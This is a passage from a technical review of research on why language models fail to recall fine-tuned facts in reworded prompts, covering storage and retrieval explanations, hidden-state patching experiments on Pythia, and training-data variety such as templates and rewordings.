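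One explanation for the failure is that co-occurrence is easier to learn than the relation. Once learning co-occurrence has reduced the loss as far as possible, further training does not teach the model the relation. The proposed remedy, active forgetting, trains the model, resets the upper two thirds of its layers to their original values, and trains it again on the same text. The reset raises the loss, so the lower layers keep learning. For the 8-billion-parameter model, multiple-choice accuracy rose from 58.2% to 71.3%, and accuracy on questions that combine two facts rose from 38.8% to 51.2%. On recent real facts from Wikipedia, active forgetting raised accuracy on combined questions from 61.3% to 66.2%, while rewriting the facts as referencing text raised it to 74.6%.

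The division between layers is not entirely clean. Training only the lowest third of the layers did not help overall, and multiple-choice accuracy fell to 51.2%. Zhang, Li and Wu think that the lower layers also learn co-occurrence when they are the only layers trained. The referencing text may also have given the models practice at reasoning, because they must connect two statements through a color in each passage, much as they must connect two facts to answer a combined question.

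The most important result for recall is that the model scored 100% on simple questions. Training on ten direct wordings of each fact was enough for it to answer a question in another form, even though its knowledge was apparently little more than co-occurrence. A fact stored this way can be queried, though it may be hard to reason with. The experiment supports the claim that training text affects how a model stores a fact, but it does not explain why Pythia recalled no capitals after a list entry.

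### Pretrained models and short statements

Allen-Zhu and Li's models had never processed anything except biographies and questions about them. A pretrained model has already met many sentences that express the same thing in different ways, which might help it link a new fact to its subject. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, repeated the experiment with pretrained models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters. They used 10,000 people with one biography each, and questions about half of them. In a short version of the paper from 2026, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues give these accuracies for Llama-3.2-3B on the other half:

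| Detail, in the order of the biography | Biographies first, then questions | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 78.9% | 89.0% |
| Birth city | 47.8% | 89.4% |
| University | 21.7% | 79.4% |
| Job | 19.1% | 74.5% |
| Employer | 16.4% | 64.8% |
| Blood type | 31.3% | 51.3% |
| Mean | 35.9% | 74.7% |

The failure is milder than in a model trained from scratch, but it is still large. The numbers in the first column also fall steadily from the birth date to the employer. The storage explanation predicts this, because later details have more text in front of them for the model to rely on. Blood type is an exception, probably because there are only eight to choose from. Pythia-2.8B, which averaged 10.5% when the questions came second, follows the pattern less closely, since it did worse on birth dates than on birth cities.

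The researchers also separated the effects of the question format and the missing text. They trained a probe to predict a person's job from the hidden state after a question, then applied it to the hidden state after a statement. When the statement came at the end of the usual biography, the probe's accuracy was very different from its accuracy on questions. When they cut the biography to the name and the job sentence, the difference was less than ten percentage points. Changing a statement to a question therefore had little effect compared with removing the earlier sentences.

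Another probe supports the same conclusion. It predicted the job from either the full preceding text or just the name and the job sentence. In the model that learned the biographies first, the probe was only 48% as accurate with the shorter input as with the full text, compared with 82% after mixed training.

Both results fit the storage explanation well, but Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues attribute the failure to retrieval because both Llama models could complete the biographies almost perfectly. Jang and colleagues likewise hold that a failed request does not show that the fact is missing. The disagreement is partly about what "stored" means. The Llama models had stored nearly everything if completing the original text counts as storage, but many of the facts were missing if the subject alone has to lead to the answer.

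Pretraining may also reduce how much variety a model needs. In *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 100 biographies of the same kind and scored answers by the share of correct words they contained. The score was 0.12 with the original biographies alone and 0.96 when they added five rewordings in the same order. Llama therefore did not need shuffling, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's model reached only 41% with five rewordings in a fixed order. Pretraining may not explain the whole difference, because their model had to learn a thousand times as many people.

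Short statements are a harder test for the storage explanation, because they contain no birthday or university for the model to use as a shortcut. Pan and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 60 one-sentence facts, half of them with the name first and half with the description first. These are the scores on questions that follow the order of the original sentence:

| Model | Name first, one wording | Name first, with 30 rewordings | Description first, one wording | Description first, with 30 rewordings |
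|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3B | 0.23 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 4B | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

Most of the models fail here too, so shortcuts through other details can't be the general cause. Heinzerling and Inui found that RoBERTa could recall most of its learned birthplaces in a new wording after at most 500 examples. This is hard to reconcile with a broader storage explanation, in which the model ties the answer to the exact words of the sentence. Allen-Zhu and Li's model, by contrast, was trained on questions about 50,000 people and still failed on questions about the rest.

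Storage also seems to be a small part of the problem for facts that the largest models learn in pretraining. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode 95–98% of the facts tested but fail to recall 26–34% of them directly. When the models reason before answering, the failures fall to 11–12%. This is compatible with Allen-Zhu and Li, who expect good storage when the training data repeats facts in many wordings, as web text often does. But it shows that a model can still fail to recall a fact it has encoded well.

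### Models that read in both directions

A left-to-right model learns to predict each detail from the text before it, so always presenting the details in the same order harms recall. Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether a model that also uses the text after a gap avoids this problem. They used a model similar to BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words. To build it, they changed their GPT-2 so that every position could use every other position, and hid about 15% of the words in each biography. At test time, they followed each question with as many blanks as the answer required, and the model filled them in.

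The model did well on birth dates and majors but poorly on the other details, no matter how varied the biographies were. Allen-Zhu and Li attributed this to how well the words of an answer predict each other. When training hides "Bellevue" but leaves "WA" visible, the model can use the state to predict the city and rely little on the person's name. The day, month and year of a birth date don't predict each other, and many majors are single words. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that extracting knowledge from such a model may be close to impossible unless the answer is one word or several independent words.

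Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?*, report nearly the opposite. They collected 12,290 facts from Wikipedia's "Did you know" column and trained models on each fact 1,000 times. Their main bidirectional model was Flan-T5, which reads its input in both directions and then writes the answer from left to right. They trained it to fill in hidden stretches of text, and trained left-to-right models in several ways:

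| Model and training | Direct question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-770M, hidden stretches | 46.1% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, next token | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hidden stretches | 16.1% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, generated questions | 6.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, generated questions | 19.1% | 15.8% |

The direct questions stay close to the original sentence and ask for its main subject, so they resemble the gaps that Flan-T5 learned to fill. Flan-T5 also keeps a clear lead over Qwen on the reworded questions, but it scored lower on questions about another part of the same fact, with 25.6% to Qwen's 36.2%.

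The next-token results are a poor baseline. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.9% of the direct questions correctly before training and 1.5% afterwards, and its accuracy on previously learned facts fell from 58.5% to 45.3%. Since 1,000 repetitions did not improve its answers, something in the training or the answer format must have gone wrong. Zhang, Yu and colleagues cite the difference in format between training and testing as one cause.

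The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the models learned to fill different gaps. Allen-Zhu and Li selected each word for prediction with 15% probability, so when their model had to predict one word of a two-word answer, the other was untouched 85% of the time. Flan-T5 had to fill in whole stretches of text, which can include every word of an answer. It was also already pretrained, while Allen-Zhu and Li trained their model from scratch. Their result shows that hiding scattered single words is a bad way to teach facts, but it does not show that reading in both directions prevents recall.

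Pan and colleagues provide further evidence against the general claim. They fine-tuned LLaDA, a diffusion language model that generates answers by filling in masked tokens over several steps, using the text on both sides of each token. On the 100 biographies without rewordings, it scored 0.89, compared with 0.12 for Llama. The share of tokens masked during training varied at random. On the one-sentence facts, masking a fixed half or three quarters of the tokens could work just as well, although results differed considerably depending on the share.

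They then trained Llama on a similar task, giving it a biography with some tokens masked and having it write out the complete text from left to right. Its score rose to 0.97, again without rewordings. When the researchers replaced the masked biography with random tokens, the benefit disappeared. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had suspected that Flan-T5's advantage came from its architecture, because left-to-right models trained on hidden stretches still did worse. Pan and colleagues' result makes the training task a more likely explanation, at least for small sets of facts.

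Masking different tokens on each pass works somewhat like shuffling sentences, since a clue present in one pass may be missing in the next. *KItCAT* (2026) applies the idea to ordinary next-token training by corrupting some of the input tokens. Across four document collections, this raised the average score on questions from 17.6 to 27.7 without rewording the text. The gain is what one would expect if models tie facts too closely to the exact words before them. Most of the answers were still wrong, however, and combining corruption with rewordings worked better than corruption alone.

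## The view that the fact was learned but the way to retrieve it was not

A model that fails on a reworded prompt may lack the fact, or may only lack practice retrieving it. Ordinary fine-tuning can't show which, because the model learns the fact and its wording from the same sentences. Jang and colleagues therefore trained their models in two stages, first on templates and then on the facts they would test.

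### Practice before the facts

In the first stage, two copies of Pythia-410M learned the same 1,000 invented capitals. The statement-only model saw each capital only as a statement. The five-template model also saw it in four other templates: a label with a value ("Capital of A: B."), a question with its answer, a user asking an assistant the same question, and an instruction ("Name the capital of A: B."). The two training sets had the same number of tokens.

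In the second stage, both copies learned 1,000 new capitals from statements alone. They processed identical text, so any difference in how well they recall the new capitals must come from the first stage, which did not mention them. These are the exact-generation accuracies on 300 of the new capitals:

| Template | Statement-only | Five-template |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" (trained) | 0.995 | 0.997 |
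| "I know that the capital of X is" | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| "The capital city of X is" | 0.885 | 0.885 |
| "The city that is the capital of X is" | 0.895 | 0.801 |
| "The capital of X:" | 0.024 | 0.993 |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.000 | 0.977 |
| "X capital:" | 0.000 | 0.227 |
| "X's capital is" | 0.039 | 0.165 |

The five-template model recalls almost every capital after a list entry, although it learned them from the same sentences as the model that recalls none. Weaker learning of the facts does not explain the difference. On the trained wording, the two models gave the first token of the right answer nearly the same probability. Their losses differed by 0.043 nats (a unit of log probability), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The right answer also led the strongest wrong one by about the same margin in both models.

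The result holds in several other settings. When Jang and colleagues trained a model on five relations at once, practice with the other templates raised recall after a list entry to between 0.970 and 0.991 for every relation. Without it, the model had recalled a third of the birth years and almost none of the other facts. Recall rose from 0.048 to 0.997 for Llama-3.2-1B on capitals, and from zero to 0.836 for Pythia-410M with LoRA in the second stage. Results were similar on two new sets of invented countries.

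Qwen2.5-1.5B is a partial exception because it recalled 60% without practice, though practice still raised this to 99.7%. The retrieval explanation can account for the 60% if Qwen's pretraining included enough similar text, but the experiment didn't examine that text.

The table also shows that the benefit is narrow. The list entry appeared in neither stage, but it is the practiced template "Capital of X:" with a dash in front, and "The capital of X:" is almost as close. The two templates that share no pair of adjacent tokens with any practiced template, "X capital:" and "X's capital is", still fail for most capitals. Both put the country before the word "capital", which none of the five practiced templates does. The gap $G$ between the trained template and the mean of the others falls from 0.591 to 0.276, but the worst-template accuracy rises only to 0.165. The first stage therefore taught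 the model to answer requests that resemble the practiced ones, rather than requests in general.

Recall even fell by about nine percentage points for one template, "The city that is the capital of X is". Jang and colleagues relate the exceptions to the importance of a prompt's last words, but this prompt ends exactly like the trained statement, so its ending can't explain the drop.

Practice in the first stage also helped when its answers were wrong or when it used currencies instead of capitals, so the benefit that carries over is not knowledge about capitals.

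### Replacing the context state

The two-stage result does not show whether practice helped by teaching the model to retrieve facts or by changing how it stored the new ones. To test whether the statement-only model already had the capitals in usable form, the researchers changed its hidden states while it processed a prompt, without changing its weights.

They began with the context state, just before the answer. While the model processed "- Capital of X:", they replaced this state with the one from "The capital of X is" for the same country, trying this at several of the model's 24 layers. At layer 4, the replacement raised recall from 0.000 to 0.963, slightly above the 0.948 they got by rewriting the list entry to end in "is". Using a random vector of the same size instead did not restore any recall.

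The opposite replacement, inserting the list entry's context state into the trained prompt, reduced accuracy from 0.997 to 0.023. The rest of the prompt kept its trained wording, so the earlier hidden states are not enough for recall when the context state is wrong.

The inserted state might have carried the answer with it, because it came from a prompt about the same country. To check, the researchers took states from prompts about other facts. The table gives accuracy on the list entry, where layer 0 is the input to the first layer:

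| Source of the inserted state | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same country, "The capital of X is" | 0.948 | 0.963 | 0.779 |
| Another country, "The capital of X is" | 0.948 | 0.951 | 0.701 |
| "The currency of X is" | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.757 |
| "The population of X is" | 0.948 | 0.928 | 0.735 |
| "The weather today is" | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.018 |
| Random vector | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

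A state from a prompt about another country works nearly as well as one from a prompt about the right country, so the experimenters were not supplying the answer. A state from a prompt about currency also works, so the state doesn't need to indicate that the request is for a capital. The model must get both the country and the relation from the rest of the list entry.

At layer 0, inserting the state has the same effect as changing the final colon to "is", so even a state from "The weather today is" works. By layer 6, that state restores almost none of the capitals, while states from prompts about a country still restore more than 70%. By then, the useful state must contain something the model has computed from a request about a named subject.

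Replacing the hidden state at the country name had no effect at any tested depth. The model's processing of the name in the list entry was therefore not the obstacle, or at least correcting it alone was not enough.

Replacing a whole state changes many things at once, so Jang and colleagues looked for a smaller change that would do the same work. They computed a single direction from prompts that contain no relation at all:

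$$u = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\Big[h(\text{“The value of } x \text{ is”}) - h(\text{“The value of } x\text{:”})\Big]$$

Here $C$ is a set of country names, $h$ is the context state at layer 4, and $u$ is the average difference in $h$ between prompts ending in "is" and prompts ending in a colon. Adding a scaled copy of $u$ to the context state of each failing prompt raised recall from 0.000 to 0.921 after the list entry and from 0.024 to 0.983 after "The capital of X:". A direction computed in a model trained on birth years worked almost as well for capitals, with recall of 0.910.

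The researchers used the same vector for every prompt, so it can't have supplied 300 different answers, and the model doesn't need a separate correction for each fact. To test whether this direction is necessary, they took the average difference between the context states of the trained prompt and the list entry, which restores recall when added, and removed $u$ from it. Recall fell to 0.010. Not all of that drop is specific to $u$, because removing random directions equally similar to the average difference also reduced recall, to 0.151.

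In Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding the direction raised recall after the list entry from 0.603 to 0.993. But removing the direction from the average difference still left recall at 0.944, and inserting the list entry's state into the trained prompt lowered accuracy only to 0.550. Qwen apparently has other ways to recall a fact after a list entry, so the single direction explains the failure in Pythia better than it explains recall in general.

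### Changing the state only during training

The context states also differ between the two models from the first experiment. In the statement-only model, the states for the list entry and the trained prompt start out similar and move apart in later layers, while in the five-template model they stay much closer together. If fine-tuning links an answer to the context state that precedes it, this closeness could explain why a fact the five-template model learned from a statement is also available after a list entry.

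Jang and colleagues tested this by changing the context state while the model learned. They started with the statement-only model at the end of its first stage and trained it on the usual statements about new capitals. For each sentence, they either left the context state alone or shifted it towards the state of another template:

$$d_f = \bar h^{\,f} - \bar h^{\,\text{trained}}$$

The first term is the average layer-4 context state for template $f$, and the second is the average for the trained template. They computed both from the earlier capitals, so the shift contained no information about the new ones. After training they stopped shifting the state and tested the model normally, with these results for "The capital of X:":

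| Model and facts | Targeted shift | Random shift | No shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, capitals | 0.943 | 0.100 | 0.024 |
| Pythia-410M, birth years | 0.983 | 0.445 | 0.246 |
| Pythia-1.4B, capitals | 0.904 | 0.332 | 0.266 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, capitals | 0.993 | 0.722 | 0.482 |

Accuracy on the trained wording was still at least 0.99 in every case. A model can therefore learn to recall a fact after a colon without processing a sentence in which a colon comes before the answer, and without help at test time. For Qwen, a random shift accounts for nearly half of the gain, so some of the benefit may come from varying the state during training.

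The shifts came from three templates, the list entry, the label with a value and the question, and "The capital of X:" was not one of them. But the answer comes after a colon in all three, as it does in that prompt. Since one direction helps with both failing prompts in the earlier test, the shifts probably included much of what was needed for "The capital of X:". The experiment doesn't show that the same method would help with "X's capital is".

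This result also complicates the retrieval explanation. The shifted and unshifted models started with the same weights and learned from the same sentences, and differed only in their updates while learning the new facts. The shift must therefore have changed how the model stored the facts or how it learned to retrieve them during that stage, but the experiment doesn't show which.

### Questions before documents

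Two years earlier, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, had found that practice with questions helps most when it comes before the new text. They used Wikipedia articles about films from 2023, which were mostly new to Llama-2. The usual procedure is to train a model on documents first and teach it to answer questions afterwards. They reversed the order, training first on questions and articles about other films, and called this pre-instruction-tuning. These are the shares of questions about the new films that the models answered exactly:

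| Training | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| New articles only | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| All articles, then questions about other films | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| All articles mixed with questions about other films | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Questions about other films, then new articles | 28.6% | 49.7% |
| Questions and articles about other films, then new articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |

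Adding a round of questions alone at the start raised the smaller model's score further, to 48.1%. With the usual order, accuracy stayed at 30.2% even when the researchers included the new articles again in the question stage, so the failure was not caused by the models forgetting those articles while learning to answer questions.

The gains support the claim that a model can learn something useful about retrieval before it learns the facts. But on their own, questions about other films added just one percentage point for the smaller model and eight for the larger one, although the simplest version of the retrieval explanation predicts that they should be enough. Articles about other films without questions didn't help the smaller model either. The large gain came from combining the two. Within the combination, the smaller model reached 38.2% when the repetitions of each film's questions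 came before the repetitions of its article, and 27.2% in the opposite order.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model learns to encode a document in a way that suits later questions, an explanation that concerns storage as much as retrieval. In an article about *Oppenheimer*, for example, the sentence "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" doesn't name the film, so the model has to connect the editor with a title that appeared much earlier. Training the model on both articles and questions about the same films could teach it to make such connections.

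They also tried their method on the fictional biographies from Allen-Zhu and Li. Llama-2 7B answered 29.6% of the questions correctly after training on the biographies alone, and 58.1% when it had first trained on questions and Wikipedia articles about unrelated subjects. Practice can therefore help, if it comes first, even with the kind of text that gives the best evidence for the storage explanation.

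### Recognizing a fact without recalling it

Recognition tests are another way to check whether a model has learned a fact that it fails to recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, compared recognition with recall in eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on 150 invented facts, each stated in ten different ways, such as "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali". Then they asked the model to name the cure, to confirm the correct one and to reject a wrong one. None of these questions appeared in training.

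All eight models learned to judge proposed answers before they could produce the answers. At some points in training, a model could judge answers with accuracy well above chance while recalling almost nothing. The gap usually closed with more training, but in one of the smaller models it lasted throughout. The gap could open and close while the training loss fell steadily, so it was not visible in the loss.

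Recognition also lasted longer than recall when the researchers went on to train the models on unrelated facts. Recall collapsed, while recognition declined gradually and settled at a higher level. A similar gap between recall and recognition appears in much larger models. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, but it accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

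A failure to recall a fact is therefore poor evidence that the weights contain nothing about it. But recognition requires less than recall, because the question already contains the proposed answer. A weak association between "Hoibalbali" and the disease might be enough to confirm the cure and to reject a name that never appeared with it. This reading also fits what happened when Davidson and colleagues replaced the answers with new ones and continued training. The models produced only the new answers but accepted both the old and the new ones as correct.

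Pythia's failure is more severe because, after a list entry, the right capital also failed to rank first among the candidates. Interventions on the context state can show that such a model has the fact in a form suitable for recall, but recognition tests can't.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, found a similar gap for facts that a model knew before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical multiple-choice questions and tested it on general trivia. Its accuracy when writing answers fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, but its accuracy when choosing among answers to the same questions barely changed. For 77% of 300 questions that the model had answered correctly only before fine-tuning, the main fault was the format or length of the reply, and putting four worked examples in the prompt recovered 90% of the answers. Much of this loss was a failure to give the answer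 in the expected form, which is a milder problem than failing to retrieve it.

Rewording may not do much to hinder large models' recall of well-known facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* compares questions that stay close to a Wikipedia sentence with more natural rewordings, and finds no significant difference in any of 104 tests across 13 models. Recall was lower for rare facts and for questions that reversed the order of the original sentence. Both versions were ordinary questions, so the tests did not include a change as large as the one from a statement to a list entry. The training data also probably contained many of these facts in several wordings. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that Pythia's difficulty with rewording extends to frontier models.

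### Are these two different failures?

The interventions show that the statement-only model had learned the capitals. With its weights unchanged, the model produced the right capital even when the inserted state came from a prompt about another country's currency, so it must have reached the answer from the country's name in the failing prompt. If the storage explanation is that a fact learned in one wording has no usable link to its subject, it is wrong about these facts.

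Someone defending the storage explanation could reply that the inserted state restores part of the trained sentence, since most of its effect comes from the difference between "is" and a colon. The answer might be attached to the country's name and the ending together, so that neither is enough alone. Patching can't rule this out, and the result from shifting the state during training fits it well. For one-sentence facts, the dispute is partly about whether to call a missing ending a storage problem or a retrieval problem. In practice, one small change, the same for every fact, makes the answers available.

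Patching also has a more general limitation, which Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*. It overwrites whatever the model had computed at the patched position, so it can show that a state is sufficient for recall, but not whether that part of the model normally retrieves the fact or passes on information from elsewhere. They replaced weights instead of states, switching a pretrained model to the fine-tuned weights at chosen positions as it processed a prompt and leaving the earlier computations intact.

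The facts were about invented films and their actors. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last position before the answer restored nearly all recall, while using them at every other position restored almost none. In some cases, either position alone was enough, so models can retrieve a newly learned fact while reading the name or just before answering.

In Gemma and Llama 3, Nief and colleagues separated the second route into two parts. The attention weights, which control how information moves between positions, could come from a model trained on the same kind of sentence without the tested facts. The weights specific to those facts were in other components, mainly in later layers. This supports the idea that part of retrieval is a skill that applies to many facts. But the route through the last position was much weaker in a larger Pythia model, so this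 division may not apply to the smaller Pythia in the experiments on capitals.

The retrieval explanation is still hardest to reconcile with the failure that Allen-Zhu and Li could not repair. They trained the model on questions about 50,000 people, which gave it far more practice than the 1,000 capitals in the first stage of the Pythia experiment. They tried full fine-tuning with three learning rates and two settings for weight decay, which limits the size of the weights, and LoRA with many combinations of ranks. None of these methods gave good recall for the other 50,000 people.

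One possible reason is that the practice came too late. Timing clearly matters for biographies and articles, but it doesn't seem to be a barrier in general. In Heinzerling and Inui's work, a few examples helped RoBERTa after it had memorized the birthplaces, and the direction restored recall in Pythia after the model had finished learning.

The training text is a more likely reason. In "The capital of Velmora is Tessrin", the model can predict the capital only from the country's name, so it has to link the two. In a biography with a fixed order, it can predict the employer from the birth date and university, so it may form no strong link from the name to the employer. Questions about other people can't create that link for someone who appears in none of them.

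A mathematical model of this process helps to show what is missing. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, study a simplified transformer that first learns facts from statements and then learns to answer questions about some of them. They prove that, under certain conditions, the question format can become a trigger for the stored facts, including those that fine-tuning never revisits. Fine-tuning has to cover enough of the wordings in which the model originally learned the facts. Let $N_f$ be the number of facts in fine-tuning, $K$ the number of wordings the model saw for each, and $|\mathcal R|$ the number of wordings in the whole collection. Facts can remain stored but inaccessible when

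$$N_f K = O(|\mathcal R|)$$

So the product on the left is at most a constant times the number of wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li used about 50 wordings for each detail and fine-tuned on 50,000 people, so $N_f K$ was roughly a thousand times $|\mathcal R|$. Poor coverage therefore can't easily explain their result. In the sentences that Xu and Chen analyze, the subject is always next to the wording that expresses the relation, and no other details can identify the answer. Their theory fits facts like the capitals much better than it fits the biographies.

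There is also evidence that a model can recall a fact without storing it in a generally useful form. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes facts that help a model infer something new from facts that it can only recall. How easily a linear probe could read a fact before fine-tuning predicted whether the fact would help with inference better than recall did, and it remained predictive after the analysis controlled for recall and for how often the subject appeared. Because the test involved inferring new facts rather than answering reworded questions, it supports the storage explanation only indirectly.

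The experiments on capitals and on biographies therefore seem to have produced different failures. In the capitals experiments, the model has a link from the subject to the answer but can't use it when the prompt ends in an unfamiliar way. In the biography experiments, the link itself seems to be weak or missing. The two failures are easy to confuse because early practice can prevent both. Allen-Zhu and Li found that including varied biographies of some people in the training data changed how the model stored facts about people with only one biography. Their probes could then read those people's details at earlier positions in the text.

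Researchers could test the explanations by applying the interventions from the capitals experiment to the biographies. They would ask the model that failed on the biographies about Anya's employer and, as it processed the question, insert an average of the context states found just before the employer in many other people's biographies. They would use an average because the state from a single biography might carry that person's employer. If the model then answered Meta Platforms, it must already have had a link from Anya's name to the company. If it still failed, and the same intervention worked in a model trained on shuffled biographies, the storage explanation would be right about this kind of text.

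Jang and colleagues gave practice only before the new facts or alongside them, so the capitals still need to be tested with practice afterward. The statement-only Pythia would first learn all its capitals, then see some of them in list entries, and the researchers would test it on the rest. If later practice worked equally well, the model would have needed only a way to retrieve capitals it had already stored. If only earlier practice worked, the benefit would have to come from a change in how the model learned the capitals.

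## The view that varied training data is what matters, and how such data is made

The storage and retrieval explanations differ on what happens inside the model, but in the experiments behind both, changing the training text fixed much of the failure. Rewording and shuffling the biographies raised accuracy on questions from 9.7% to 96.6%, and training Pythia with other templates let it recall new capitals after a list entry. According to the data explanation, the form of the training text determines how well a model recalls a fact, whatever the mechanism. If that is right, a developer can fix recall without knowing whether storage or retrieval failed.

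### Question-answer pairs and articles

Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) ran the largest comparison of training formats in *From Style to Facts*. Their first results, with Google's 2024 model Gemini 1.5 Pro, matched the common advice that fine-tuning works for style but not for facts. To teach style, they rewrote chatbot conversations in ten tones, such as formal and sarcastic, and fine-tuned a separate model on each. Another model then matched replies to tones with 96.3% accuracy. To teach facts, they fine-tuned Gemini on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sports events that took place after its training data ended. It answered 11% of the questions about them correctly.

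These two tasks differ in several ways at once. A tone is very little information, and the model practices it in conversations much like the ones in the test. The Wikipedia task involved hundreds of facts, many of them numbers, and the model read articles but had to answer questions. To separate these factors, the researchers varied each of them:

| Variable | Values |
|---|---|
| Number of facts | 20, 200 or 4,000 |
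| Kind of fact | Numerical, categorical or emotional |
| Subject | Real, fictional, or a persona for the model to adopt |
| Training format | Question-answer pairs, longer conversations that contain such a pair, answers in character, Wikipedia-style articles, or worked reasoning problems |
| Test format | Direct question, casual question, question addressed to the subject, blank in an article, unfinished sentence in an article, or reasoning problem |

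The roughly 4,000 reported experiments consist of six tests on each of nearly 700 models, all fine-tuned with LoRA. Each format received about the same amount of text. For 20 facts, this was 200,000 characters, enough for 777 question-answer pairs or 100 articles.

With 20 facts, accuracy was generally highest when the test had the same format as the training data, except with articles. Training on articles gave low accuracy on every test, especially direct questions, and models trained on question-answer pairs were better at completing articles. Training on question-answer pairs came close to the best result on every test except reasoning, and it also worked when the test question was casual or addressed to the subject. Training on worked reasoning problems prepared models poorly for direct questions.

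Zhao and colleagues suspect that facts in articles are hard to reach because they sit in the middle of a long text, which resembles the storage explanation. A simpler cause may also be that the answer is a large part of a question-answer pair but a tiny part of an article, so most of what the model learns to predict in an article has nothing to do with the answer.

Numbers were harder to learn than categories. Wrong numbers nearly always had the right order of magnitude but were rarely close to the correct value. Accuracy also fell as the number of facts grew from 20 to 4,000, even though the researchers increased the amount of training text and the number of passes over it. Whether the subject was real, fictional or a persona made little difference. The 11% on Wikipedia facts therefore reflects several difficult conditions combined and is a poor estimate of how well fine-tuning can teach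 facts in general.

Gemini 1.5 is now several generations old, but later work supports the main result. *Data Doping or True Intelligence?* (2025) compares fine-tuning tasks built from the same facts. Models retained 48% of the facts after training on question-answering and fill-in-the-blank tasks, 17% after translation and 20% after converting text to structured data. The same pattern appeared in different model families, and larger models retained more after every task.

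### Variety or just more training?

Zhao and colleagues kept the amount of rewriting constant, so their results show which formats work best but not whether mixing formats helps. Mixing is also hard to test fairly, because adding wordings usually increases the amount of training.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, included a control for this. They converted 11,842 multiple-choice exam questions into true/false statements, sentences with a blank and open questions, with three wordings in each format. A model passed a format if it answered at least two of the three wordings correctly. These are the results for GLM4-9B on questions that were not in its training data:

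| Training data | Passed at least one format | Passed all four formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only | 81.6% | 12.1% |
| 30% of questions in all four formats, the rest as multiple choice | 90.4% | 17.0% |
| All questions in all four formats | 92.2% | 19.6% |

The two middle rows use the same number of training examples. More multiple-choice practice improved multiple-choice scores but didn't raise the share of questions passed in all four formats, while the mixture raised that share by five percentage points. The numbers in the first column are inflated because a model can pass a true/false item by guessing.

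This experiment shows that practice in several formats helps a model use knowledge it already has, as the retrieval explanation predicts, but it did not teach the model new facts. The gain was modest, and a larger model needed the practice less. Without any of this training, GLM4-32B passed all four formats on 26.0% of the questions, more than the smaller model did with full training.

### Writing the rewordings

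Writing templates by hand takes the least work. A person writes several wordings for a relation, and a program inserts each subject and answer. Someone checks each template only once, and a template changes a fact only if its wording is wrong. ParaRel, a collection that Elazar and colleagues published in 2021, has about eight templates per relation.

A language model can supply more paraphrases. In *UniArk*, Yang, He and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 one template for each relation and a description of the relation's meaning, then asked for 40 paraphrases, including five of at most seven words and five of more than fifteen. People removed the ambiguous ones and near duplicates, and the researchers repeated the process until they had enough. This produced 1,526 templates for 40 relations, or about 38 each.

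Some facts, such as what happens to Zorvathine when it cools, don't fit a template. A model has to rewrite each of these separately, and it may change the fact by accident. Liu and colleagues used four language models to guard against this. One of them, chosen at random, rewrote the question. Two others checked that the meaning and the answer were the same, that the new version made sense on its own, and that it could be graded. The researchers kept the rewrite if both checkers approved and dropped it if both objected. If the two checkers disagreed, the fourth model decided.

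Even after these checks, human judges found that the rewrite kept the original answer in only 91.7% of their judgments. An error rate of about 8% may be tolerable for questions about things a model already knows. It is more serious for new facts, because each bad rewrite is a false statement and the model has no earlier knowledge that contradicts it. When the answer is a single name, a program can also check that the subject and the answer both appear in the text. This would catch a missing name, but not a sentence that wrongly calls Tessrin the largest port in Velmora.

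Question-answer pairs can come from either method. For a biography or another text with several facts, the developer can also reorder the sentences. Each sentence must first make sense alone, so the developer has to replace "she" or "he" with the person's name. A program can then shuffle the sentences without a language model, and six sentences have 720 possible orders. Shuffling fails if the meaning depends on their order, as when a sentence begins "Two years later".

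### One fact, and a thousand

Suppose a developer wants to teach a model 1,000 invented capitals and uses ten templates. For Velmora, the training examples might be:

| Kind of template | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 4 | "The capital of Velmora is Tessrin." |
| Question and answer | 3 | "Q: What is the capital of Velmora? A: Tessrin." |
| Label and value | 2 | "Capital of Velmora: Tessrin." |
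| Instruction | 1 | "Name the capital of Velmora: Tessrin." |

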